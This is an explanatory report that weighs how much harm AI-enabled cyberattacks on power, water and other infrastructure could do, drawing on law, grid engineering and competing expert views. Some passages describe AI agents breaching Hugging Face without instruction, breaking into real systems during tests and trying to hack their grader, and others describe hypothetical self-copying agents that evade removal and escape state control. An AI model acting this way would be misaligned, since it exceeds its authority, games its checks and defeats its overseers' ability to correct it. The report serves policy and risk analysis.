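# How much harm could AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure do?

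## What is being bounded, and how computers control infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society needs daily: power, water, fuel, hospitals, transport, communications and payments. Computers run nearly all of it. Some handle data, such as bills, patient records and bank transfers. Others open valves, set the speed of pumps and switch high-voltage lines. An intruder can stop a service through either kind of computer, and can sometimes also damage machinery through the second.

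The strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models have become skilled at breaking into computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, says that the company's model Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

People disagree widely about how much harm AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure could do. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, wrote in *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* that AI able to attack infrastructure on its own could threaten harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons. Yet McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that, as of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its power grid. Much policy depends on how much harm is possible. If the worst case is a few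 days of disruption and a large repair bill, ordinary security spending, insurance and policing are roughly the right tools. If the worst case is tens of thousands of deaths, the problem is comparable to pandemics and war, and expensive precautions such as withholding an AI model from release become much easier to justify.

### Four different questions

"How bad could it be?" can mean four different questions, and some of the disagreement comes from people answering different ones. Someone who says that hacking could kill a million people and someone who says that it won't do so this decade can both be right. For a blackout across a large part of a country, the first question is how much damage is physically possible if every vulnerable machine obeyed the attacker at once. That limit is very high but not very useful, because it ignores the work the attacker would have to do. The second is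 how much a capable attacker could achieve, which is less because attackers have limited staff and time, and defenders respond. The third is how much anyone would attempt, which may be less again, because a government that could black out a rival has to expect retaliation and a criminal gang wants to get paid. The fourth is how likely the blackout is in a given year, which depends on the other three and on luck.

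In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, the research group GovAI studies a $100 billion attack. It separately considers technical feasibility, then operational capacity (an attacker's ability to prepare, coordinate and sustain operations against many different targets), and then willingness.

An upper bound is the largest harm that could plausibly occur, stated in deaths, money or duration, with the assumptions it rests on. It mostly answers the question about what a capable attacker could achieve. It is a different quantity from the average harm per year, and a formula from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, helps to show why. For each type of attack they write expected yearly harm as

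E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the expected harm from one success. AI could raise any of the three. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a $100 billion attack has a return period of 200 years, meaning a 0.5% chance each year. Its expected cost is then $500 million a year. Ordinary cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, on the estimate that Anterola and colleagues use, so the rare attack would add a thousandth to the average. Anyone looking only at averages would ignore it. Over ten years, though, it would have nearly a 5% chance of happening.

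### Units and confidence

A bound also needs a unit, because an attack can be severe when measured by deaths, money or duration and mild by another of these measures. A failure of card payments could cost billions and kill almost nobody, while contaminated water could kill people with little economic damage. A convenient unit for blackouts is the person-day, meaning one person without electricity for one day, but it doesn't account for the added danger of long blackouts. Three million people without power for a day and 100,000 people without it for a month both come to about three million person-days, but the month is surely more dangerous because backup generators run out of fuel and people run out of stored water and medicine.

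The word "plausibly" also needs a probability. People might use "worst case" for a loss with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded or for one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the two may differ many times over. Even the cost of everyday cybercrime is uncertain. The $500 billion figure has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, a figure that Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. Estimates for an attack that has never happened should span more than the tenfold range of that confidence interval.

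### Where official thresholds fall

Lawmakers and AI companies have already had to set numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

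The details narrow this a good deal. The law's cyberattack clause applies only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, a gang that used a model as an adviser and blacked out a city would fall outside that clause, however many people died. The money test also covers only property. Much of the cost of a blackout is lost output from places such as idle factories and closed shops, and it is unclear how much of that a court would treat as lost property.

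The first version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to a comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced that threshold with California's definition, almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

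OpenAI uses two thresholds for harm. Its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, addresses "severe harm", which means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. SB 53 also counts serious injuries towards the 50. OpenAI's wording omits them, though it presents the figure as an example of severe harm and not as the full definition. The higher threshold may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*.

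The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a code for makers of general-purpose AI, commits signatories to assess "systemic risk" throughout a model's life. For infrastructure, its reporting rule depends on the kind of damage rather than the size. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a developer must report within two days if its model has led to "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. A blackout that engineers repaired in three days might not count as irreversible.

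The table puts these figures on one scale. The bands are a convention, with edges near the official numbers.

| Band | Deaths | Economic loss | Official thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Up to 50 | Under $1 billion | None |
| Major | 50 to 1,000 | $1 billion to $100 billion | SB 53, RAISE Act and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, all at the lower edge |
| Severe | 1,000 to 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, near the lower edge |
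| Mass-casualty | Over 100,000 | Over $1 trillion | None |
| Unrecovered | Any number | Permanent loss | None |

The harm thresholds in OpenAI's policy are at least 40 times higher than those in the state laws for people and 200 times higher for money, if "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion. An attack could therefore count as catastrophic under California law but fall far short of severe under OpenAI's policy. The $100 billion grid scenario, for example, is a hundred times California's money threshold but still below OpenAI's.

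Neither these numbers nor the capability levels at which companies add safeguards are estimates of what an attack would do. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber levels describe what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's single level refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". They found no cyber threshold in the policy that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adopted in February 2026. OpenAI's placement of Astra at its top level, "Critical", describes the model's skill, and how much damage that skill could do depends on the machinery being attacked.

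### From office computers to machinery

Engineers separate information technology, which handles data, from operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. At a water plant, information technology includes email and billing, while operational technology includes the small industrial controllers that read sensors and drive pumps, and the screens staff use to monitor them. Companies try to keep the two on separate networks, but they usually leave some connections between them because managers want production figures and equipment makers want to do maintenance remotely.

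Intruders tend to start on the office network, where there are more people to deceive and more contact with the internet. They then look for wider permissions, a connection to the operational network, and finally the machines they want to reach. Anterola and colleagues describe how to calculate the chance that such an attack succeeds. Getting in is the easy part to model, because any one route is enough. If a deceptive email works 30% of the time and a software flaw 20% of the time, at least one works 44% of the time. The later steps must all succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Five steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance of about 3%, while five with an 80% chance each give 33%. A moderate improvement at every step, which a capable AI assistant might provide, can therefore make the whole attack much more likely to succeed.

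The model leaves out correlation between steps, as its makers acknowledge. A team that is good at one step is probably good at the others, so multiplying average success rates tends to understate what the best attackers can do.

To cause physical harm, an intruder with access to operational technology also has to understand the particular plant, since a command that is dangerous in one may do nothing in another. Many plants have independent safety systems, and staff can often run equipment by hand. Some attacks, however, can do harm without reaching operational technology. Hospitals and payment systems depend directly on data, and a company that has lost its office network may shut down its own machinery as a precaution.

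### How a grid fails and restarts

Electricity grids need special attention because most other infrastructure depends on them. A grid stores very little energy relative to what it carries, so generators must produce almost exactly what customers use, second by second. The grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe, indicates whether supply matches demand. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls. Their momentum covers the gap for a few seconds while automatic controls raise output. Over longer periods, human operators forecast demand, schedule power stations, keep some in reserve and reroute power when a line fails. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines grid stability as the ability to keep voltage and frequency within safe limits through sudden changes, such as the loss of a large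 generator.

Protective relays are the last automatic defence. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency and disconnects equipment when the reading leaves the safe range. This ends a short circuit in a fraction of a second, before it can burn out a transformer. If the frequency drops too far, other relays cut power to whole districts to save the rest of the grid.

The same devices can spread a failure. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, its power shifts at once to neighbouring lines. If they overload, their relays disconnect them too. The grid may split into islands, some with too little generation. In those islands, the frequency falls until the generators' own relays disconnect them to prevent damage, which worsens the shortage. A cascading blackout of this kind began in Ohio in August 2003, without an attacker, when a few lines failed while an alarm system was not working.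 It cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

A cascade of this kind affects a wide area but is usually short, because the relays have protected most of the equipment from damage. Relays therefore matter to the upper bound on harm. People lose power if an attacker makes relays disconnect healthy equipment, but if the attacker stops them from acting during a fault, the equipment itself may break, and large transformers can take many months to replace.

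Restarting a dead grid is slow even when nothing has broken. Most power stations need outside electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls. Operators therefore begin a "black start" with the few that don't, such as some hydroelectric dams and stations with diesel generators or batteries. These stations energise a line to a larger station, which then starts, and together they form an "island" of powered grid. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks, since too much demand at once would lower the frequency and black out the island again. They then match the islands' frequencies and join them. The process takes hours to days. It also requires working communications and controls that the operators can trust, and an attacker might have disabled or tampered with either.

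It is unclear whether changes in the grid are making it easier to black out. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) argues that solar panels, batteries and scattered control systems multiply the targets an adversary would have to disrupt. Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, told McDonnell that the expanding grid gives adversaries a "growing surface of attack". They could both be right, since an attacker may find it easier to disrupt some part of a larger grid but harder to disrupt all of it. The difficulty of disrupting all of it matters more for an upper bound on harm. But *Surfing the Wave* also notes that aggregators and start-ups now control the output of many small sources. If one company's computers control thousands of batteries, an attacker may be able to disrupt them all by compromising that company.

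### What part the AI plays

In the most familiar kind of "AI-enabled attack", a person runs the attack and uses a model for help, such as writing code or explaining an unfamiliar system. In another kind, a person picks the goal and AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) do the work. The tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* run roughly from the first kind to the second. The lowest tier covers technical assistance with known methods. The middle tier covers removing the bottlenecks that stop small organisations from attacking on a larger scale. In the highest tier, a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high-level desired goal", or can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human intervention.

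The remaining possibility is that agents attack without anyone telling them to. This has happened, though not to infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounts how an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, the article reports. OpenAI classes the risk of models escaping their developer's or user's control as "loss of control", separately from its cyber tiers.

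The distinction affects which of the four questions is hardest to answer. When AI helps people, it mainly changes what an attacker can achieve, and the attacker's motives are the familiar ones of states and criminals. GovAI judges that fear of retaliation or escalation significantly restrains leading states outside active conflict. That reasoning does not apply to an AI agent acting on its own, which has no territory to retaliate against and may do damage as a by-product of another task. Such an agent may also have no reason to cause a blackout, and the record of past behaviour is too short to estimate how often one would try.

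## The view that attacks disrupt and are then repaired

One common view is that a cyberattack can seriously disrupt infrastructure, but engineers usually restore service within hours or days. People who hold this view accept that hackers can get into power grids. They expect the harm to stay limited because corrupted software is easier to repair than a bombed power station, and because few attackers have both the ability and a reason to do more damage.

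Tom Johansmeyer's *Lights Out* (2025) argues for this view. Johansmeyer, a doctoral researcher at the University of Kent who also works in reinsurance, examines the fear that a hostile state will black out a country by hacking and that riots will follow. When he presented historical evidence that blackouts from hacking had been mild, people asked him, "What about riots?" He treats unrest as a sign that an attack has been extremely severe.

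### From attack to blackout to riot

The feared scenario requires attackers to get into the grid, cause a wide outage and keep it going while crews work to end it. The public must then turn violent. Johansmeyer thinks each of these steps could easily fail. Few attacks get as far as sabotage (he counts eight against energy targets among 873 incidents in a public database), and the effects of those few have been brief. He attributes this to "reversibility", meaning how easily and quickly people can undo the damage.

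His main evidence is a comparison with blackouts that had other causes. The person-day figures in the table below are rough estimates, made by multiplying the two columns before them. The Hurricane Ida figure assumes 2.5 people per household, and the 2003 figure is too high because many customers got power back sooner.

| Blackout | People affected | Duration | Person-days | Unrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
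| New York, 1977 | 9 million | 25 hours | 9 million | Yes |
| Northeastern US and Canada, 2003 | 50 million | 29 hours | 60 million | No |
| Hurricane Ida, Louisiana, 2021 | 2.5 million | About a week | 18 million | No |
| Cyberattack on Ukraine, 2015 | 230,000 | 1 to 6 hours | 10,000 to 58,000 | No |

Johansmeyer considers the 2015 attack the most damaging cyberattack on a grid. By this measure, the 2003 blackout was about a thousand times larger.

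In April 2022 Russian hackers tried and failed to cut power to about 2 million people in Ukraine, using malware designed to hinder repairs. Johansmeyer accepts that a successful attack might have cut power for longer than earlier ones did, but he thinks a week or more was unlikely. That November, conventional strikes left 4.5 million Ukrainians without power, and he concludes that Russia turned to bombing because hacking had not achieved its aims. This is good evidence that hacking was the weaker weapon. But the malware also shows that attackers can deliberately make damage harder to reverse, so future outages could last longer than past ones.

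Blackouts in New York have led to different levels of unrest. The city stayed calm in 1965. In 1977 there was looting and arson, and unrest accounted for up to 80% of the economic damage, according to a 1978 study. In 2003 there was little looting, and restaurants sold food cheaply before it spoiled. Johansmeyer attributes the difference to grievances that existed before the blackouts. In the research he reviews, people are more likely to riot when they have little to lose and the state looks weak, and earlier unrest is the best predictor of unrest after a disaster. Louisiana had no unrest after Hurricane Ida in 2021, even though the storm struck a year after another major hurricane and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

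How rare such unrest is depends partly on the definition. Johansmeyer found 22 cases worldwide since 1970 in which a natural disaster led to unrest, while other researchers have counted 176 and 225. He includes only openly political violence or unrest, which seems to leave out much looting.

A larger problem is that riots are a poor measure of harm. Ida killed more than 80 people, some through heat exhaustion, without any riot. A much longer blackout could kill thousands of people in hospitals and overheated homes, also without causing riots. Johansmeyer's evidence is therefore reassuring about social breakdown but is little help in estimating deaths.

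The comparison with hurricanes is also imperfect, because recovery from a cyberattack could be faster or slower. A storm knocks down power lines and floods roads, whereas a cyberattack may leave all the equipment intact, which should make repair faster. But a storm hits one region and then moves on. Johansmeyer expects recovery to be quick partly because unaffected regions send help, and less help would be available if an attacker hit many regions at once. An attacker can also strike again during repairs.

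### Why temporary harm makes a weak threat

The older work that Johansmeyer draws on is mostly about war. In "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" (2011), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be potentially lethal, serve a purpose and be political, and that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. Erik Gartzke, in "The Myth of Cyberwar" (2013), worried that this could become an academic dispute about a word. He asked instead whether hacking can, like military force, make an opponent give way or take what the opponent holds.

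Gartzke thinks a cyberattack on its own mostly can't force a government to make concessions. A threat works when the target fears large and lasting losses. A government that expects to restore power within days has little reason to concede, and once the blackout is over, nothing it does will recover what it lost. The attack also angers the victim and reveals which weakness to fix.

Even proving that a cyber threat is real tends to undermine it, because the proof helps the defender. Gartzke calls offensive cyber advantages "use and lose" capabilities. He contrasts them with stealth aircraft, which the United States could reveal in the 1990s without making them much less useful, because other countries were slow to find countermeasures.

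Gartzke argues that temporary damage is useful mainly to an attacker who is ready to follow it with conventional force. He uses Pearl Harbor as an example. If Japan's bombs in 1941 could only have disabled American ships for hours, days or perhaps weeks, Japan would still have brought the United States into the war, but it would have gained very little time to seize oil fields and fortify its conquests. Gartzke therefore expects cyberwar to favour strong states over weak ones. He allows, however, that a "cyber Pearl Harbor" might come from a foreign power that had decided it could fight the US military directly.

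He doubts that hacking suits terrorists either. They depend on causing fear, and he expects a blackout or a locked bank account to cause anger and frustration instead.

All of this concerns what attackers would attempt, not what they could achieve. Gartzke sets aside the losses during an outage because they shouldn't change a government's later decisions. But an upper bound on deaths depends on those losses.

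Ransomware is also a partial counterexample. Ransomware gangs lock a company's files and sell the key, so they profit from harm that is temporary if the victim pays. This works when the victim can't restore its systems quickly and each day of delay is expensive, as can happen at a hospital or a fuel supplier.

### Why large attacks are hard to prepare

Other arguments concern what attackers are able to do. Max Smeets, in *A Matter of Time* (2018), argues that cyberweapons can do harm only for a limited time. A tool that exploits a software flaw stops working on a machine once someone installs a fix. How soon that happens depends on the flaw, the attacker's means of access, the damaging code, and who the attacker and defender are. Smeets concludes that this time limit favours great powers, and suggests that it may explain why states have deployed cyberweapons less than spying tools.

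The problem gets worse as the number of targets grows. Suppose an attack needs ten footholds to work on the same day, and each has a 90% chance of surviving until then. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten survive is 35%. The attacker can prepare spares, but that takes more skilled people.

In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Smeets explains that physical sabotage takes engineers as well as hackers. Before releasing Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, its makers (reportedly the United States and Israel) built a replica of part of the Iranian plant and tested their code on real centrifuges. He also describes legal obstacles. Many countries have set up military cyber commands since about 2010, but few have used them to cause damage. Some commands, such as those of Germany and the Netherlands,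 need a mandate from parliament to operate, and a force that can't operate in peacetime has trouble recruiting and training good people.

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), offers a more general explanation of why cyber operations disappoint. Hackers, like spies, work in secret and turn the victim's own systems against the victim. Getting in and staying hidden take a lot of effort, and this creates a trade-off between three things:

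- **Speed** is the time from the start of an operation to its effects.
- **Intensity** combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- **Control** is the attacker's command of the system and of the resulting effects.

An attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. For example, an operation prepared in a hurry tends to do less damage and be less predictable. Maschmeyer tested this theory on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine that began in 2013. He chose this conflict as a hard test because Russia, a leading cyber power, had years to practise on a much weaker neighbour. He still found that the trade-off limited what Russia achieved.

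In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Jason Healey argued that Maschmeyer ignores several key factors when he concludes that cyber operations are of limited use. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), accepting that cyber operations have many uses but maintaining that they become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

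The trade-off limits an attack's usefulness to the attacker more than the harm it does. An attacker can give up speed if they have years to prepare, or control if they don't care who gets hurt. NotPetya, malware that hit Ukraine in 2017 and spread to companies in many other countries, caused about $10 billion in losses, according to the figure Johansmeyer uses. The spread may have been a failure of control, but it made the total harm much larger.

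Supporters of this view rarely say how much harm attacks could do at most. Tim Maurer is an exception. He wrote in 2011, as Gartzke reports, that a digital Pearl Harbor would kill fewer people than the original, which killed about 2,400 Americans. Johansmeyer's judgements about the 2022 attempt also imply a limit: two million people without power for less than a week, or under 14 million person-days, somewhat less than Hurricane Ida caused.

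### What the argument takes for granted

These limits depend on the past being a good guide to the future. Johansmeyer grants that a lack of precedent doesn't rule out something worse, but he asks for strong justification from anyone who predicts it. That standard is reasonable for typical years but much less so for rare extremes. An event that happens once every 200 years on average has about a 90% chance of not happening in a given 20-year period. Two decades without a catastrophic cyberattack are therefore almost as likely if such an attack is a 1-in-200-year event as if it is impossible.

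Johansmeyer fairly points out that near misses could have been milder as well as worse. This matters for estimating the average loss, but an upper bound depends only on how much worse they could have been. He also credits better security for the mild record of recent years. If he is right, that record is a guide to the future only as long as defenders keep up with attackers.

The argument is also strongest if attackers have been trying their hardest, but Gartzke, one of its supporters, holds that states hold back because they would gain little. If he is right, the lack of severe attacks is weak evidence that states couldn't carry one out. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry malware in 2017, suspects that China, Russia and the United States are stockpiling their most advanced methods. "We don't really see what they have, only what they use," he says in Wilson (2026), *The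 AI cyber threat is already here*. Smeets's work suggests that such a stockpile would need constant replacement, though a rich state could pay for that.

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence against this objection. Russia had attacked the same grid before and had little reason for restraint, yet its cyberattacks achieved less than its bombing. But Russia could reach Ukrainian power stations with missiles, and an attacker without that option might put far more effort into hacking.

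Finally, the view assumes that skilled labour stays scarce. Much of what Smeets and Maschmeyer describe requires the time of experts, who must find flaws, replace expired tools and learn how a particular plant works. AI models can already do some of this, including finding unknown flaws. Wilson writes that attacks on industrial equipment have historically needed highly specialised knowledge and months of expensive planning, and that experts think the balance between attackers and defenders has recently shifted most in this area.

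AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws, which should make cyberweapons stop working sooner. But Wilson reports that organisations are now finding flaws faster than they can safely fix them. US officials blamed rushed updates for outages in November 2026 that grounded air traffic across the country.

### Where sceptics stand now

Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, takes a position between the two camps. He told Wilson that the threat is "not as bad as people want to imagine" but "worse than most people realise". Like Johansmeyer, he thinks talk of theoretical worst cases distracts from more immediate dangers, which for him are AI-assisted crime and warfare. But he is less confident about the defence, believing that defenders could win but won't.

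Some experts still expect the damage from even a serious attack to be repaired. In Skinner (2026), *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, Syracuse University law professor William Banks said that a successful breach of part of the US grid would leave customers without power for "days or weeks", until someone fixed it.

Emerson Brooking was more alarmed. He told Newsweek that a "cyber 9/11" is much closer than it was a few years ago because AI lets more attackers find and exploit flaws, potentially in hundreds of targets at once. He expects recovery from such an attack to be slow or impossible.

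An Emerson T. Brooking co-wrote "Welcome to Cyber Realism", a 2023 article on US cyber strategy that Johansmeyer cites to support his scepticism. He is probably the Brooking Skinner mentions, since the name and field match, but Skinner describes that Brooking only as an expert on international security policy and doesn't mention the article. Even if they are the same person, his concern doesn't mean he has changed his mind about 2023, because he attributes it to what AI tools have made possible since then.

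## The view that an attack could kill many people or cause collapse

Brooking fears attacks on hundreds of targets, with a slow or impossible recovery. This combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that a single campaign could cause a national catastrophe, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, after which the country would rebuild. The other is that the damage could be global or permanent. A national catastrophe requires an attack that is both widespread and prolonged. Permanent damage also requires some reason why people could never repair it, which is much harder to establish.

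### Fragile systems and more capable attackers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a national catastrophe is becoming easier to cause, because infrastructure is more fragile than it looks and AI will spread the skill needed to break it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

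Some people who hold this view point to damage that would outlast the break-in. They suggest that attackers could use household thermostats to cause power surges, which could burn out large transformers that can take years to replace. At a water plant, false sensor readings could hide contamination until it had reached customers. If they are right, an attack could do lasting harm even if engineers restored the corrupted software quickly.

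They write that only states and highly skilled operatives can currently carry out sophisticated attacks of this kind, such as Stuxnet. AI could give the same ability to "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. AI programs could continuously search for flaws, adapt to defences and coordinate attacks on many targets at once. They might also make the attacker harder to identify, so fear of retaliation would restrain states less and a victim might blame the wrong country.

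Infrastructure is harder to defend because of what Hendrycks and colleagues call "patch lag". Operators may leave software unfixed for years or even decades because the plant can't stop running, the software's maker has gone out of business or other equipment works only with the old version. This weakens Smeets's argument that cyberweapons expire as victims fix the flaws they exploit, since a tool aimed at a plant that nobody updates could remain useful for a very long time.

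Hendrycks and colleagues add that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while defenders have to find them all. That is true of a single break-in but misleading for a national catastrophe, which probably requires many successful attacks. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of disabling each of a country's 100 utilities. The attacker will almost certainly disable at least one and will disable ten on average, but the chance of disabling fifty is practically zero. AI could make a catastrophe more likely by raising the chance of success at every utility. A flaw in a product that all the utilities use could increase the risk even more, because the attacks would then tend to succeed together.

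The argument therefore needs evidence that attackers can hit many sites in the same period and that, once inside, they can cause physical damage that is slow to repair. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly assert both claims. They also give no estimate of deaths or cost in their discussion of infrastructure attacks.

They do imagine a state having a larger AI cyberweapon, one that could "suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure". They class it as "subnuclear" because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. But when they sketch how an uncontrolled AI could overpower humanity, the AI kills people with biological weapons, released by robots it has hacked. Even in their account, permanent catastrophe wouldn't come mainly from attacks on power and water systems.

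### What former officials fear

In February 2026, Axios' *The Big One* described what seven former senior officials and security experts thought a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like. Former US defence secretary Leon Panetta gave one of the most severe scenarios. He worries that AI will help adversaries get into sensitive systems faster and cut the power, and perhaps also disable the backup systems needed to recover quickly. He thinks the tools will be powerful enough to "paralyze a country" and that nobody can control who has them.

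Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, raised the possibility of an accidental outage, in which a state that has broken into systems critical to food and water loses control of an AI agent there. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have already got into American infrastructure. Nakasone thinks states understand that the United States would respond to an attack, possibly outside cyberspace as well, but the threat of retaliation can't deter an accident.

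On the whole, the experts considered a targeted attack no more likely than an accidental escalation. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, was concerned about AI systems that both carry out attacks and detect them, because leaders deciding whether to retaliate might trust these systems' reports too much. If a war followed, it could kill more people than the outage.

Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was the most certain that an attack of unprecedented scale is coming, perhaps in one year or in five. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, worried most about hospitals. He said it was already theoretically possible to have an AI model pick out vulnerable hospitals and try to knock them offline.

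Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expects "the big one" to hit a few targets or one industry, such as utilities, communications, health care or transport, rather than everything, because using one's best weapons on all of them would be wasteful. This is a prediction about what attackers would choose, and it assumes that weapons are scarce. If AI makes new ones easy to make, attackers have less reason to save them. An attack on the electricity industry alone could also be catastrophic, since the other industries depend on it.

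These people have seen more secret intelligence than most commentators, so their concern deserves some weight. But they described scenarios without saying how many people would die or how long an outage would last. Panetta's scenario depends on whether an attacker can defeat, across a large area, the backups and manual procedures that utilities use to recover. Jen Easterly, who used to run the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was more modest, telling Axios that AI isn't creating entirely new cyber risk but is "scaling existing weaknesses".

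### Agents that defenders can't remove

A cyberattack would be more likely to do global or permanent damage if the attacker persisted indefinitely. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe how that might happen. They consider fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a government, and what would follow if the government lost control of one. They use the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition of a catastrophe as an event of low or unknown probability that would inflict enormous losses. Posner puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, near the bottom of the scale of such events.

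Their argument starts with what AI could already do in 2025. They go through a standard seven-stage model of a cyberattack, from gathering information to the final damage, and cite AI tools that can do much of the work at each of the first six. AI was weakest at the last stage, where the agent has to decide for itself what to do and then do it. They concede that software able to run a whole operation reliably was still only a possibility.

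Dubber and Lazar argue that states will want such agents and will use them against infrastructure, because threatening a rival's electricity, fuel and water is a way to coerce it. A government might also set up an agent to retaliate automatically if an enemy killed its leaders or cut it off from the network. They call this a "cyber dead hand", after Cold War ideas for automatic nuclear retaliation, and think it would appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. In their view, competition would push governments to field agents before testing them properly.

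The last part of the argument is that an AI agent could survive attempts to remove it. A military robot that escapes control eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas software can copy itself. An agent might spread its copies across many countries, divide its model among several machines and keep duplicates of each part. If defenders removed some parts, the remaining ones would replace them. Dubber and Lazar conclude that removing such an agent entirely could require re-engineering large parts of the world's telecommunications.

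They answer several objections:

- **Autonomous agents are too fragile.** They reply that computer networks are easier to deal with than the physical world, because traffic follows fixed formats. WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage between them without any ability to adapt.
- **Defenders would notice such large files moving around.** Thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without timely detection, and an agent could put full copies only on powerful machines.
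- **Governments could ban these weapons.** Inspectors would struggle to verify a ban, because showing a cyberweapon to an inspector reveals the flaw it uses. Code also leaks, as happened when a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools belonging to the National Security Agency.

They also admit that running a large model across distant machines is slow and needs a lot of bandwidth. They treat this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years, which seems reasonable but is a forecast.

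The main gap in the argument is that an agent could persist without its damage lasting. It might survive for years on neglected computers in other countries while a water company disconnects its plant and runs it by hand. Dubber and Lazar recommend this kind of manual backup, though they warn that many operators lack it. For the damage to last, the agent would have to keep getting back into essential systems faster than operators could clean or isolate them, and Dubber and Lazar don't show that it could. Their worked example, in which an agent wipes a country's electoral rolls shortly before a vote, is also a much smaller disaster than a tsunami.

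It is also uncertain whether states would want a weapon that copies itself, since they would be giving up control, in Maschmeyer's terms, and it might spread to their own power stations. Dubber and Lazar expect an arms race to overcome this caution, and the release of NotPetya is some evidence for their view.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related prediction and gave a date for it. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on the essay on September 12.

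Amodei reasons from the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. By his account, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he asks what would happen if a more capable swarm of agents behaved as badly. He writes that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He therefore worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). This might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more later if models kept improving without the necessary safeguards.

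That period runs from March to September 2027, so the prediction cannot be judged yet. The loss he predicts would be severe on this report's scale, though well short of collapse. He states it in money, and he had said earlier that year that hacking was not the AI risk most likely to kill. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that cyberattacks were "much less likely to kill people" than biological attacks, and that defence had some hope of keeping up. By June he was more worried about disruption, and wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had revealed risks to finance, critical infrastructure and national security.

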